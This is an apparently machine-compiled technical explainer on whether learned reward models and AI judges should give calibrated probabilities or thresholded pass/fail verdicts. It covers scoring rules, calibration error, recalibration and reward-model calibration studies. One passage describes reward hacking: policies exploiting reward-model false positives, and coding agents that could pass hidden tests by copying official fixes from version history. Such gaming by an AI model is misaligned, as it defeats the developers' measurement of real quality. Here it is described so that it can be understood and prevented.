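# Calibrated probabilities or thresholded verdicts as the output of learned reward models

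## From a reward model's score to a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, some procedure scores each answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is the policy, and the score is its reward. When no simple procedure can score the answers, developers use another model, called a reward model. The term here also covers language models prompted or trained to act as judges.

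A reward model usually computes a continuous number. If that number can serve as a probability that the answer is good, the developer can give the training algorithm the probability itself, say 0.62, as a probability reward. Alternatively, the developer can fix a threshold in advance, often 0.5, and give a verdict reward of 1 to every answer that clears it and 0 to the rest. A verdict reward discards information about how far the probability is from the threshold. Whether that loss matters depends largely on how reliable the probability is and on what a policy learns to do when small increases in it are rewarded.

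The choice between probabilities and verdicts arises because learned reward models are used alongside programmed checks. In much of mathematics and programming, a short program can compare the final answer with a known one, or run the code against test cases, and return pass or fail. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 largely on such checks, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes from this that these tasks no longer need a reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the checks take little compute and are reproducible but do not by themselves supply calibrated probabilities.

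Rule-based checkers also work on only some questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of mathematical questions from real exams had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the share fell to 45.4%. A rule also gives a nearly correct answer the same zero as a nonsensical one. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) raises this objection in arguing for graded rewards. A learned model has to judge the questions that rules can't verify, and its developer must decide whether it should give all-or-nothing verdicts as the checkers do.

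### Three routes to a probability

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives answer A a score *a* and answer B a score *b*, and the model then sets

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

This S-shaped function of the difference between two scores is the sigmoid. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) write the same model as A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths, where both strengths are positive. If each strength is the exponential of a score, this ratio equals the sigmoid.

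If answers A and B score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 that a rater prefers A to B, though both answers may be bad. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a single score has no absolute meaning. A developer can still put a single score through the sigmoid and get a number between 0 and 1, but that number is the probability of beating an imaginary answer whose score is zero, and the comparisons don't determine how good that answer would be.

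Labels on single answers avoid this difficulty. A labeller marks each answer good or bad, and a classifier learns to predict the probability of the label "good", with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. An outcome reward model is a classifier of this kind that scores a complete solution without examining the intermediate steps. Its output is the probability that the answer is correct or, strictly, that the labeller would mark it correct.

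The strict version matters when the labeller is a model. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter language model, to label whether answers matched a reference answer. They trained a reward model a tenth of that size on 160,000 of these labels. The small model's probability is therefore an estimate of whether the large model would label the answer a match. Their verifier also receives only the last line of each answer, so a faulty derivation that ends on the right line counts as correct.

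A third option is to use a judge model, which may need no extra training. The developer shows it the question and the answer and asks for "yes" or "no" (Su and colleagues ask for 1 or 0). A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can read the probability of "yes" before the model produces any text. Su and colleagues define one reward from that probability and another from the token the judge produces. The second is a sampled verdict rather than a thresholded one. If the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.62, the answer always clears a threshold of 0.5, but a sampled verdict passes it only 62% of the time, so the average over many samples approaches 0.62.

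The question in the prompt determines which event the judge's probability describes. The same text can get very different probabilities for "Does this match the reference?" and "Is this a helpful reply?" If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final "yes" is conditional on that reasoning, so a second attempt may produce a different probability.

The judge can also write its estimate as text, such as "80%". The developer then has to check that the number is meant as a probability. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which concerns agents that write research reports, a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the training code rescales the score to between 0 and 1. A rescaled score of 0.75 means three points out of four, not a 75% probability.

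A score meant as a probability may still be wrong. Such scores are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the answers given 0.9 turn out to be good.

### Eight answers and one threshold

Suppose a policy generates eight answers to one prompt, and a reward model assigns each one a probability of being good. A threshold of 0.5 converts these probabilities into five passes and three fails.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
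|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability reward | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Verdict reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answers 1 and 5 now receive the same reward, although the reward model rates answer 1 as nearly certain and answer 5 as little better than a coin toss. The scores of answers 5 and 6 differ by only 0.14 but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

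Some of these verdicts will be wrong. A good answer that passes is a true positive, a bad answer that passes is a false positive, and a good answer that fails is a false negative. If the eight probabilities are calibrated, we can calculate the expected number of mistakes. The probabilities add up to 5.2, so about 5.2 of the answers should be good and 2.8 bad. The five passes should contain 0.63 bad answers on average, more than half of which comes from answer 5. The false positive rate, the share of bad answers that pass, is roughly 0.63 out of 2.8, or 22%. The three fails should contain 0.83 good answers on average.

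Developers often report a judge's agreement with the correct labels as a single figure, which combines false positives and false negatives. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested a rule-based checker and 13 judge models on 168 mathematical answers. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the true label on 160 of them (95.24%). The eight errors could all be false positives or all be false negatives, and the two cases would affect training very differently. The paper therefore also measured precision (the share of passed answers that are good) and recall (the share of good answers that pass).

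### What the training algorithm does with the reward

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N, doesn't train the policy. The policy writes N answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers often use this method to produce training examples. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's developers sampled several replies per prompt from another company's model, GLM-5, and used a reward model to select the best for their own model to imitate. With the eight probabilities above, best-of-N picks answer 1, but with the verdicts, five answers tie for the highest score.

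Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually by a policy gradient. The algorithm samples an answer, computes the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to make that answer more probable, and takes a step in that direction proportional to the reward. Averaged over many samples, these steps raise the expected reward. Without further adjustment, though, the step for an answer with a reward of 0.3 still makes that answer more probable, only by less than a higher reward would. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, so that answers scoring below the baseline become less probable.

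Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the developers' reports cited here use in some form, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. The algorithm samples a group of answers, 32 of them in the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* (2026), and computes for each

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The advantage then replaces the reward in the update. This step, called group normalization, removes the effect of the rewards' absolute level and scale, so doubling every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages. Only the relative spacing of the rewards affects the update, and probabilities and verdicts space them differently. A group in which every answer earns the same reward provides no training signal. When training its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) discards prompts on which nearly all the answers are right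 or nearly all are wrong. Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards still matters. *GLM-5* does this in its training of agents, and so does *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

Many recipes also penalize the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, since a policy that stays close to its starting point has fewer chances to find them. Su and colleagues divide the answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting model, then subtract 0.01 times the logarithm of that ratio from each normalized reward. If each token in a 1,000-token answer is 1% more probable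 than under the starting model, the whole answer is about 21,000 times as probable and loses about 0.1 of reward. The penalty has become less common recently. GLM-5's developers removed it from their reasoning stage to speed up improvement, and the Nemotron 3.5 Super experiments also omit it.

Those errors matter because the policy changes during training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. If a reward model passes some type of bad answer, training makes that type more common, and a false positive rate measured before training no longer describes the policy's answers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies exploit reward models more, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the policy. Policies can also exploit exact checks. Nvidia's coding agents earned their reward by passing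 hidden tests, and an agent could have done so by copying the official fix from the project's version history. The developers deleted the later history from each task and blocked the commands that could download it again.

### Current practice

Developers' technical reports from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree on which tasks get binary rewards and which get continuous ones. Code and mathematics mostly get pass/fail rewards. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026) a program earns its reward only by passing every test, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses a binary, test-based reward for repairing software. Chat and other open-ended tasks get continuous scores, increasingly from generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before they score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses these because they generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and lower the risk of reward hacking. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) such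 a model compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and the training code combines the results into one reward per answer. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has dropped conventional scalar reward models and has the policy itself judge answers under written rubrics, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Learned judges can also give binary rewards. *GLM-5* describes judge models that do so in its reasoning stage, and *AgentOmnia* (2026) converts even rubric-based evaluations into 0 or 1. By contrast, the tool-use experiment in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* rewards the share of criteria that an answer meets, less deductions for forbidden actions. Where these reports explain how a continuous reward is produced, it is typically a rating or a share of criteria, and much more rarely a stated probability that the answer is good, of the kind that Su and colleagues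 tested.

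## How to tell whether a stated probability is right

A single answer can't prove a stated probability wrong. If a reward model gives an answer 0.62 and the answer turns out to be bad, the model may still have been right, because 38% of such answers should be bad. A check therefore needs many answers with known labels. Let Y be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let p(X) be the probability that the reward model states for answer X. The reward model is perfectly calibrated if

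E[Y | p(X) = v] = v

for every value v that it states. The left side is the share of good answers among those that received v.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain the practical value of calibration with a rain forecast. Someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, no other way of acting on it does better, even though a better-informed forecaster might give different numbers. The same reasoning can set the threshold of a verdict reward, but only if the scores are calibrated. If passing a bad answer does three times as much harm as failing a good one, the developer should pass answers that score above 0.75, where the two expected harms are equal.

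### Scoring rules and honest probabilities

Calibration describes a collection of predictions, but training a reward model or comparing two of them also requires a score for each prediction, and a badly chosen scoring rule can favour dishonest predictions. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and forecast something they didn't believe. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster's honest probability gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other probability gets a worse one. The standard review is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), published in a statistics journal in 2007.

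The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the penalty (p − Y)². Suppose that an answer is good with probability q and the reward model states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

The log score, or log loss, is −log p for a good answer and −log(1 − p) for a bad one. Its expected value is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and the slope of that expression as p changes is

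(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope of the expected penalty is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the only minimum is at p = q. The log score is also strictly proper.

The two rules treat confident errors very differently. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit:

| Probability stated for a bad answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
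| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

If a reward model outputs 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99, it implies ten times too few bad answers. Under the Brier score, this error adds exactly as much to the average penalty as outputting 0.509 when the true probability is 0.5. Under the log score, it adds 87 times as much. The log score is therefore a stricter test of probabilities near 0 and 1, but a few wrong labels on confident predictions can dominate it. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judge models with each rule as the reward. They limited the probabilities in the log reward to between 0.001 and 0.999 for numerical stability, and the judges trained on the Brier reward still did better on both base models they tried.

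The difference also appears if we turn the probability into a verdict at every possible threshold. Suppose passing a bad answer incurs a loss of *t* and failing a good one incurs a loss of 1 − *t*, so that the best threshold is *t*. A bad answer with stated probability *p* of being good passes at every threshold below *p*, and its loss summed over those thresholds is *p*²/2. A good answer fails at every threshold above *p*, for a total loss of (1 − *p*)²/2. These are half the Brier penalties, so the Brier score measures how well a probability works across all thresholds, with equal weight on each. Gneiting and Raftery, who credit the general result to a 1989 paper by Schervish, show that the log score weights each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). A threshold of 0.99 then gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5.

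Grading only the verdicts at 0.5 puts all the weight on that threshold. Gneiting and Raftery classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.62, stated probabilities of 0.51, 0.62 and 0.99 all produce a pass and earn the same grade. A reward model's accuracy at one threshold therefore gives no reason to trust its probabilities.

Absolute error, |p − Y|, looks like a natural alternative, but it isn't proper at all. Its expected value is

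q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

which is a straight line in p. If q is above 0.5, the line slopes down and the best report is 1. If q is below 0.5, the best report is 0. For an answer with a 62% chance of being good, the honest report has an expected error of 0.47 and a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.38. A reward model trained to minimize absolute error would learn to state verdicts. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about the linear score, which pays a forecaster the probability assigned to whatever happened. With two outcomes, that score is 1 minus the absolute error.

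*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) sketches a penalty to stop reinforcement learning from making language models overconfident. The penalty is the absolute difference between the probability a model gives its chosen option and the outcome, which is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't. As Sahoo notes, this is smallest when confidence matches the outcome, but the model has to give its probability before the outcome is known. A model with a 70% chance of being right minimizes its expected penalty by giving a probability of 1. The penalty would therefore encourage overconfidence on every question the model is more likely than not to get right. Squaring the difference would fix this.

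### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A reward model can earn a poor Brier score because its probabilities are wrong or because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. In 1973 Murphy published a decomposition that separates these causes. Group the answers by stated probability. Let group *k* contain a share *w* of all the answers, with stated probability *p* and observed frequency of good answers *f*, and let *m* be the frequency of good answers overall. Then

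Brier score = Σ *w*(*p* − *f*)² − Σ *w*(*f* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*).

The sums run over the groups. The first sum is reliability, and despite the name, lower is better. The second is resolution, which measures how much the groups differ in quality. The last term is uncertainty, which depends on the answers and not on the reward model. The proof starts from the algebra above, which gives an average penalty within a group of (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The average of *f*(1 − *f*) over the groups equals uncertainty minus resolution.

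Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers, of which 50 are good:

| Stated probability | Answers | Good answers | Observed frequency | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Reliability is 0.01, resolution is 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Averaging the 100 individual penalties gives the same result. The calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is 0.10.

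Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives each term a more concrete meaning, as a difference between two Brier scores. If we replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.3 with 0.2, the Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.16, and this improvement of 0.01 is the reliability term. If we instead replace every score with the overall frequency of 0.5, the Brier score is 0.25. The resolution is the difference between this and the corrected scores' 0.16, which is 0.09. The correction would improve the probabilities without changing any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.85 the answers that scored 0.9 would no longer pass.

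A reward model that gives all 100 answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are good, but its resolution is zero and its Brier score is the full 0.25. Brier already recognized that calibration wasn't enough. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which adds the squared errors for rain and no rain and is therefore twice the modern score. Someone who stated 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored a worse 0.42. A constant reward is useless because best-of-N has no basis for choosing among the answers, and group normalization gives every answer an advantage of zero.

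Even a good Brier score doesn't rule this out. A reward model's scores might depend only on how difficult the prompt is. If the policy's answers are good 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, the model could give every answer in the first half 0.9 and every answer in the second half 0.1. It would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09, much better than the 0.17 above. Yet all the answers to any one prompt would receive the same reward, so a policy trained with group normalization would learn nothing. Training needs resolution between answers to the same prompt, and a Brier score pooled over many prompts doesn't distinguish that from resolution between prompts.

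### Expected calibration error and its faults

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap |E[Y | p(X)] − p(X)| averaged over all answers. It was easy to calculate in the example above because the model stated only two values. But a model that states 0.8137 for one answer may never state it again, and one label is too little to estimate a frequency from. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into bins by stated probability, such as 0.8 to 0.9, compare the average stated probability in each bin with the frequency of good answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

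*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning distorts the result because opposite errors can cancel inside a bin and chance affects the observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) illustrates the cancellation with a bin in which half the predictions are 0.35 and half are 0.65, while the true frequency is 0.5. Every prediction is off by 0.15, but the average prediction is 0.5, so the binned error is zero. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true error. They also proved that for any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero when the true error is at least 0.49. When they tested an image classifier, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

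Chance, by contrast, tends to make the estimate too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reward model gives 0.8 to ten answers. The number of good ones will often be seven or nine instead of eight, and because ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, both count as errors. On average the measured gap is about 0.10, as large as the real error in the example of 100 answers. With 1,000 answers in the bin, it would be about 0.01. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes binned ECE as biased upwards. This doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, whose result assumes that chance plays no part. In a small evaluation, the upward error can easily be larger than the downward one.

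More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer answers in each. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the total bias that is smallest when the number of bins grows as the cube root of the number of test answers. With eight times as many answers, the best number of bins by this measure only doubles, and the bound halves. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also found that the least biased number of bins grows with the sample. Some evaluators put equal numbers of answers in each bin so that none is nearly empty. Sahoo did this with 1,000 questions and 11 bins, and the 95% confidence interval for one model's ECE still ran from 0.075 to 0.126. At that sample size, a difference of about 0.01 between two reward models' ECEs is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

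A deeper problem is that ECE can jump when the predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one always bad and one always good. A model that assigns both a 0.5 probability of being good has an ECE of zero. If it instead assigns 0.499 to the bad case and 0.501 to the good one, its ECE is 0.499. With binned ECE, the result for this second set of predictions depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even, because an odd number puts both predictions in the middle bin and an even number separates them at 0.5. A developer who chose between the two models by ECE would pick the one that can't tell the cases apart over the one that ranks every pair correctly and gives perfect verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

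Gopalan and Hu discuss a smoother measure that gives both models an error close to zero. It measures how much one can gain by adjusting the predictions, allowing only adjustments that change gradually from one probability to the next. Berta and colleagues keep the original definition but avoid bins. They fit a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the data and measure how much it improves a suitable score on the rest. This applies Siegert's reading of reliability to new data. On average, the resulting estimate can't overstate the true error, but a poor correction will understate it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes, however, that without assumptions about the data, no estimator of squared calibration error is guaranteed to approach the truth as the sample grows. The safest practice is to report the Brier score, which needs no bins, alongside ECE and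 its confidence interval.

### Calibration within subgroups

Calibration is measured by averaging over all the answers that receive a given score, so errors in different kinds of answers can offset each other. Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 to 1,000 answers, half long and half short. If 65% of the long answers and 95% of the short ones are good, then 80% are good overall, and no test of overall calibration will find a fault. If training then leads the policy to write only long answers, the reward model will still give them 0.8, although only 65% are good.

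Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within each of many subgroups as well:

E[Y | p(X) = v, X in group *g*] = v for every value v and every listed group *g*.

Researchers introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, to make predictions fair to demographic groups. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease risk model that is calibrated for the population but wrong for patients with a particular medical history. For a reward model, natural groups would be long answers, answers in a particular language, answers that cite sources, or answers to one type of prompt. A multicalibrated reward model would stay calibrated if the policy changed only the proportions of these groups. Gopalan and Hu also report that multicalibration over a rich enough set of groups yields predictions that do well under a large family of loss functions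 at once. One reward model could then serve developers who want different thresholds.

A guarantee that probabilities are calibrated within each group covers only the groups someone thought to list, and it fails if the policy starts producing a new kind of bad answer within one of them. Checking calibration group by group also takes far more labels than checking it overall. If 1,000 labelled answers are split across ten probability bins and 20 separate groups, each combination has only five answers on average.

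### Repairing the scores

A developer can often correct the output of a miscalibrated reward model without retraining the model. The developer collects labelled answers that the model didn't train on, fits a function from old scores to new probabilities, and applies it to every later score. The common methods differ in how flexible that function is. Two of them work on the log-odds, *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which the sigmoid turns into the probability *p*.

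Temperature scaling divides *z* by a single number T, chosen to minimize log loss on the labelled answers. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them all away from it. Temperature scaling works well when a model's high probabilities are too high and its low ones too low, but in the example of 100 answers all the probabilities are too high. The best T there is about 1.25, which changes 0.9 to 0.85 and 0.3 to 0.34. The first change is an improvement, but the second raises a probability that was already too high, so the calibration error falls only from 0.10 to about 0.095.

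Platt scaling adds a second number, so the new probability is the sigmoid of *az* + *b*. With *a* = 0.91 and *b* = −0.61, it turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.2. This corrects the example exactly, because two numbers can always fit two groups. If the errors are more irregular, the sigmoid may have the wrong shape, and more labels won't fix that.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score shouldn't mean a lower probability. It sorts the answers by score and finds the non-decreasing function closest to the labels in squared error. It does this by merging neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. If three equal groups with rising scores have frequencies of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.55 and 0.55. The resulting staircase can fit almost any non-decreasing pattern, but it needs more labels to avoid fitting noise. Answers on the same step get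 the same probability, so a reward based on that probability can no longer distinguish them.

None of these methods improves the ranking of the answers. Temperature scaling also never moves a score across 0.5, so it leaves every verdict at that threshold unchanged. When Li and colleagues applied it to the probabilities of a judge built on Gemma-2-9B, ECE fell from 0.1285 to 0.0827, and the judge's agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.74%. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can move a score across the threshold, which can turn a pass into a fail.

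Kumar and colleagues point out that when a method outputs a continuous range of probabilities, its remaining error is hard to measure, for the reasons given above. They propose fitting a smooth function and then replacing its values within each bin with their average, so that the model outputs only a limited number of probabilities and an evaluator can check each one. Any correction also depends on the answers used to fit it. A policy in training soon produces different answers, so the developer has to collect new labels to find out whether the correction still holds.

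### What preference pairs can't determine

These repairs presuppose labels on single answers. Reward models trained on the Bradley–Terry model have only comparisons, and their training penalty for a pair in which the rater preferred A to B is

−log sigmoid(*a* − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. This is the log score applied to the event "the rater prefers A". Because the log score is strictly proper, the expected penalty is smallest when the sigmoid of the difference equals the true share of raters who prefer A. If 82% do, training pushes the difference towards 1.5. The training data don't need several raters per pair, since one rater's choice on each of many similar pairs has the same average.

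Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no preference probability, so training fixes only the differences between scores. Each comparison raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, so it doesn't directly change their average. The overall level of a trained model's scores depends on its starting parameters and on how it generalizes from other prompts, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Thies and colleagues describe a common convention that makes the strengths of the compared items add up to 1. This sets the level arbitrarily, and a set of eight bad answers gets the same total as a set of eight good ones.

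Group normalization removes any constant shared by the answers to one prompt, so preference probabilities can still rank those answers usefully during training. A thresholded verdict, however, depends on that arbitrary constant. A score of 0.49 becomes 0.62 under the sigmoid and passes a cut-off of 0.5, but if the constant had been lower by 1, the result would have been 0.38 and the same answer would have failed. Temperature scaling can calibrate the preference probabilities, but it can't determine the constant. Platt scaling on individually labelled answers fits one offset *b* for all prompts, which isn't enough if each prompt has its own constant.

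The preference probabilities may be wrong if raters don't behave as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. If 82% prefer A to B and 82% prefer B to C, each score difference is about 1.5. The differences add up to 3, so the model must predict that 95% prefer A to C, whatever raters actually prefer. Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee calibration on longer lists. Thies and colleagues proved that a model can be calibrated on smaller sets of items and miscalibrated on complete rankings, even when its predictions follow the extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two items.

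## How well calibrated reward models and large pretrained classifiers are

Research on image classifiers first showed that a large network can be accurate but badly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, and that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest and most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated, so large networks are not inevitably overconfident.

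Pretraining encourages language models to be well calibrated, because it grades their next-token probabilities with the log score. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions, if the questions were suitably formatted. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning made calibration worse, although adjusting the temperature corrected much of the error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same change on a multiple-choice exam, where the ECE rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after fine-tuning. A likely cause is that reinforcement learning rewards the answer a model gives and not the probability behind it. If one answer receives a higher average reward than the others, the expected reward keeps rising as the model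 moves probability onto that answer, just as the linear score favours a report of 1. Most judge models have been trained this way.

There is more reason to expect calibration from reward models trained on comparisons, because their training loss is the log score. Bai, Jones and colleagues checked this before using such models as rewards in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Models trained on helpfulness comparisons gave probabilities that closely matched how often people chose each answer, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. They argued that the scores could therefore be trusted as rewards as long as the policy's answers stayed close to the training data.

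### Choosing the best of four answers

Thies and colleagues tested a wider range of reward models, taking the Bradley–Terry models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public test. In the categories they used, each prompt comes with four answers, one of them correct. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities that each answer is the best, then pooled all the predictions and calculated the ECE with ten bins.

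The better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings didn't match exactly. Some of the agreement is arithmetic. If two reward models both assign their top answer a probability of 90% on average, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the more accurate one has the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. But a useless model that assigned every answer 25% would have an ECE of zero.

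The ranking by ECE agreed most closely with accuracy on safety and on spotting answers that don't address the question. It agreed least with accuracy on mathematics and on precise instructions, such as a required format. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies gradually in the first two categories, while a small error in the other two can make the whole answer wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested. As they describe it, the ECE pools predictions from all the categories, so the weak correlation for mathematics means that a model's overall calibration predicts its mathematical accuracy poorly. It doesn't show that the models' probabilities are less well calibrated on mathematical answers.

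### Predicting whether a solution will succeed

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers often interpret the score as the probability that the solver, the language model writing the solution, will reach the right final answer from that step. This probability depends on the solver. After the same three correct lines, a strong model may nearly always finish the problem while a weak one usually fails, but the reward model's input includes only the question and the lines, so it gives both solvers the same score.

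Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured the resulting error. They let each solver continue from the same point several times and estimated the true probability from the share of correct final answers. Their main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open process reward model, on MATH500, which contains competition problems of mixed difficulty, and on the harder 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

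| Solver | MATH500: solved at first try | ECE | ECE after repair | AIME: solved at first try | ECE | ECE after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
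| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the error was overestimation. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker solvers. This holds on MATH500, but on AIME the pattern is closer to the reverse, with the largest error for the solver that gets the most problems right. Perhaps the weakest solver's attempts look wrong enough for the reward model to give them low scores, while the stronger solvers write plausible steps that still usually lead to a wrong answer.

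To repair the scores, Park and colleagues collected continuations for 500 training questions and trained a new output layer for the reward model. The layer outputs several quantiles instead of one probability. The true success probability should fall below the 10% quantile in only one case in ten, so the training loss for that quantile weights overestimation by 0.9 and underestimation by 0.1. The table shows the results for the median. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression generally reduced the error less, because they change every score of 0.8 to the same new number, regardless of the question. The new layer can also use what the reward model has computed about the type of problem and the position of the step. The error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is near zero, but a constant prediction of zero would do about as well, because that solver almost never succeeds.

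The size of these errors matters when a developer uses the score to decide how many answers to sample. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, the number needed for a probability *C* of getting at least one correct answer is

N = log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*),

rounded up. For *C* = 0.99, N is 2 if *p* is 0.9 and 44 if *p* is 0.1. Park and colleagues used this formula to set the budget for best-of-N, with a maximum of 64 answers. The original scores led to an average of about one answer per MATH500 question for every solver, because before the solver has written anything, the reward model sees only the question. Llama-3.2-1B then got 23% right, compared with 48% when it always wrote 64 answers. With the repaired scores it wrote about 41 answers per question and got 46% right. The original reward model chose the winning answer in all three cases, so its ranking was useful even though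 its probabilities were far too high.

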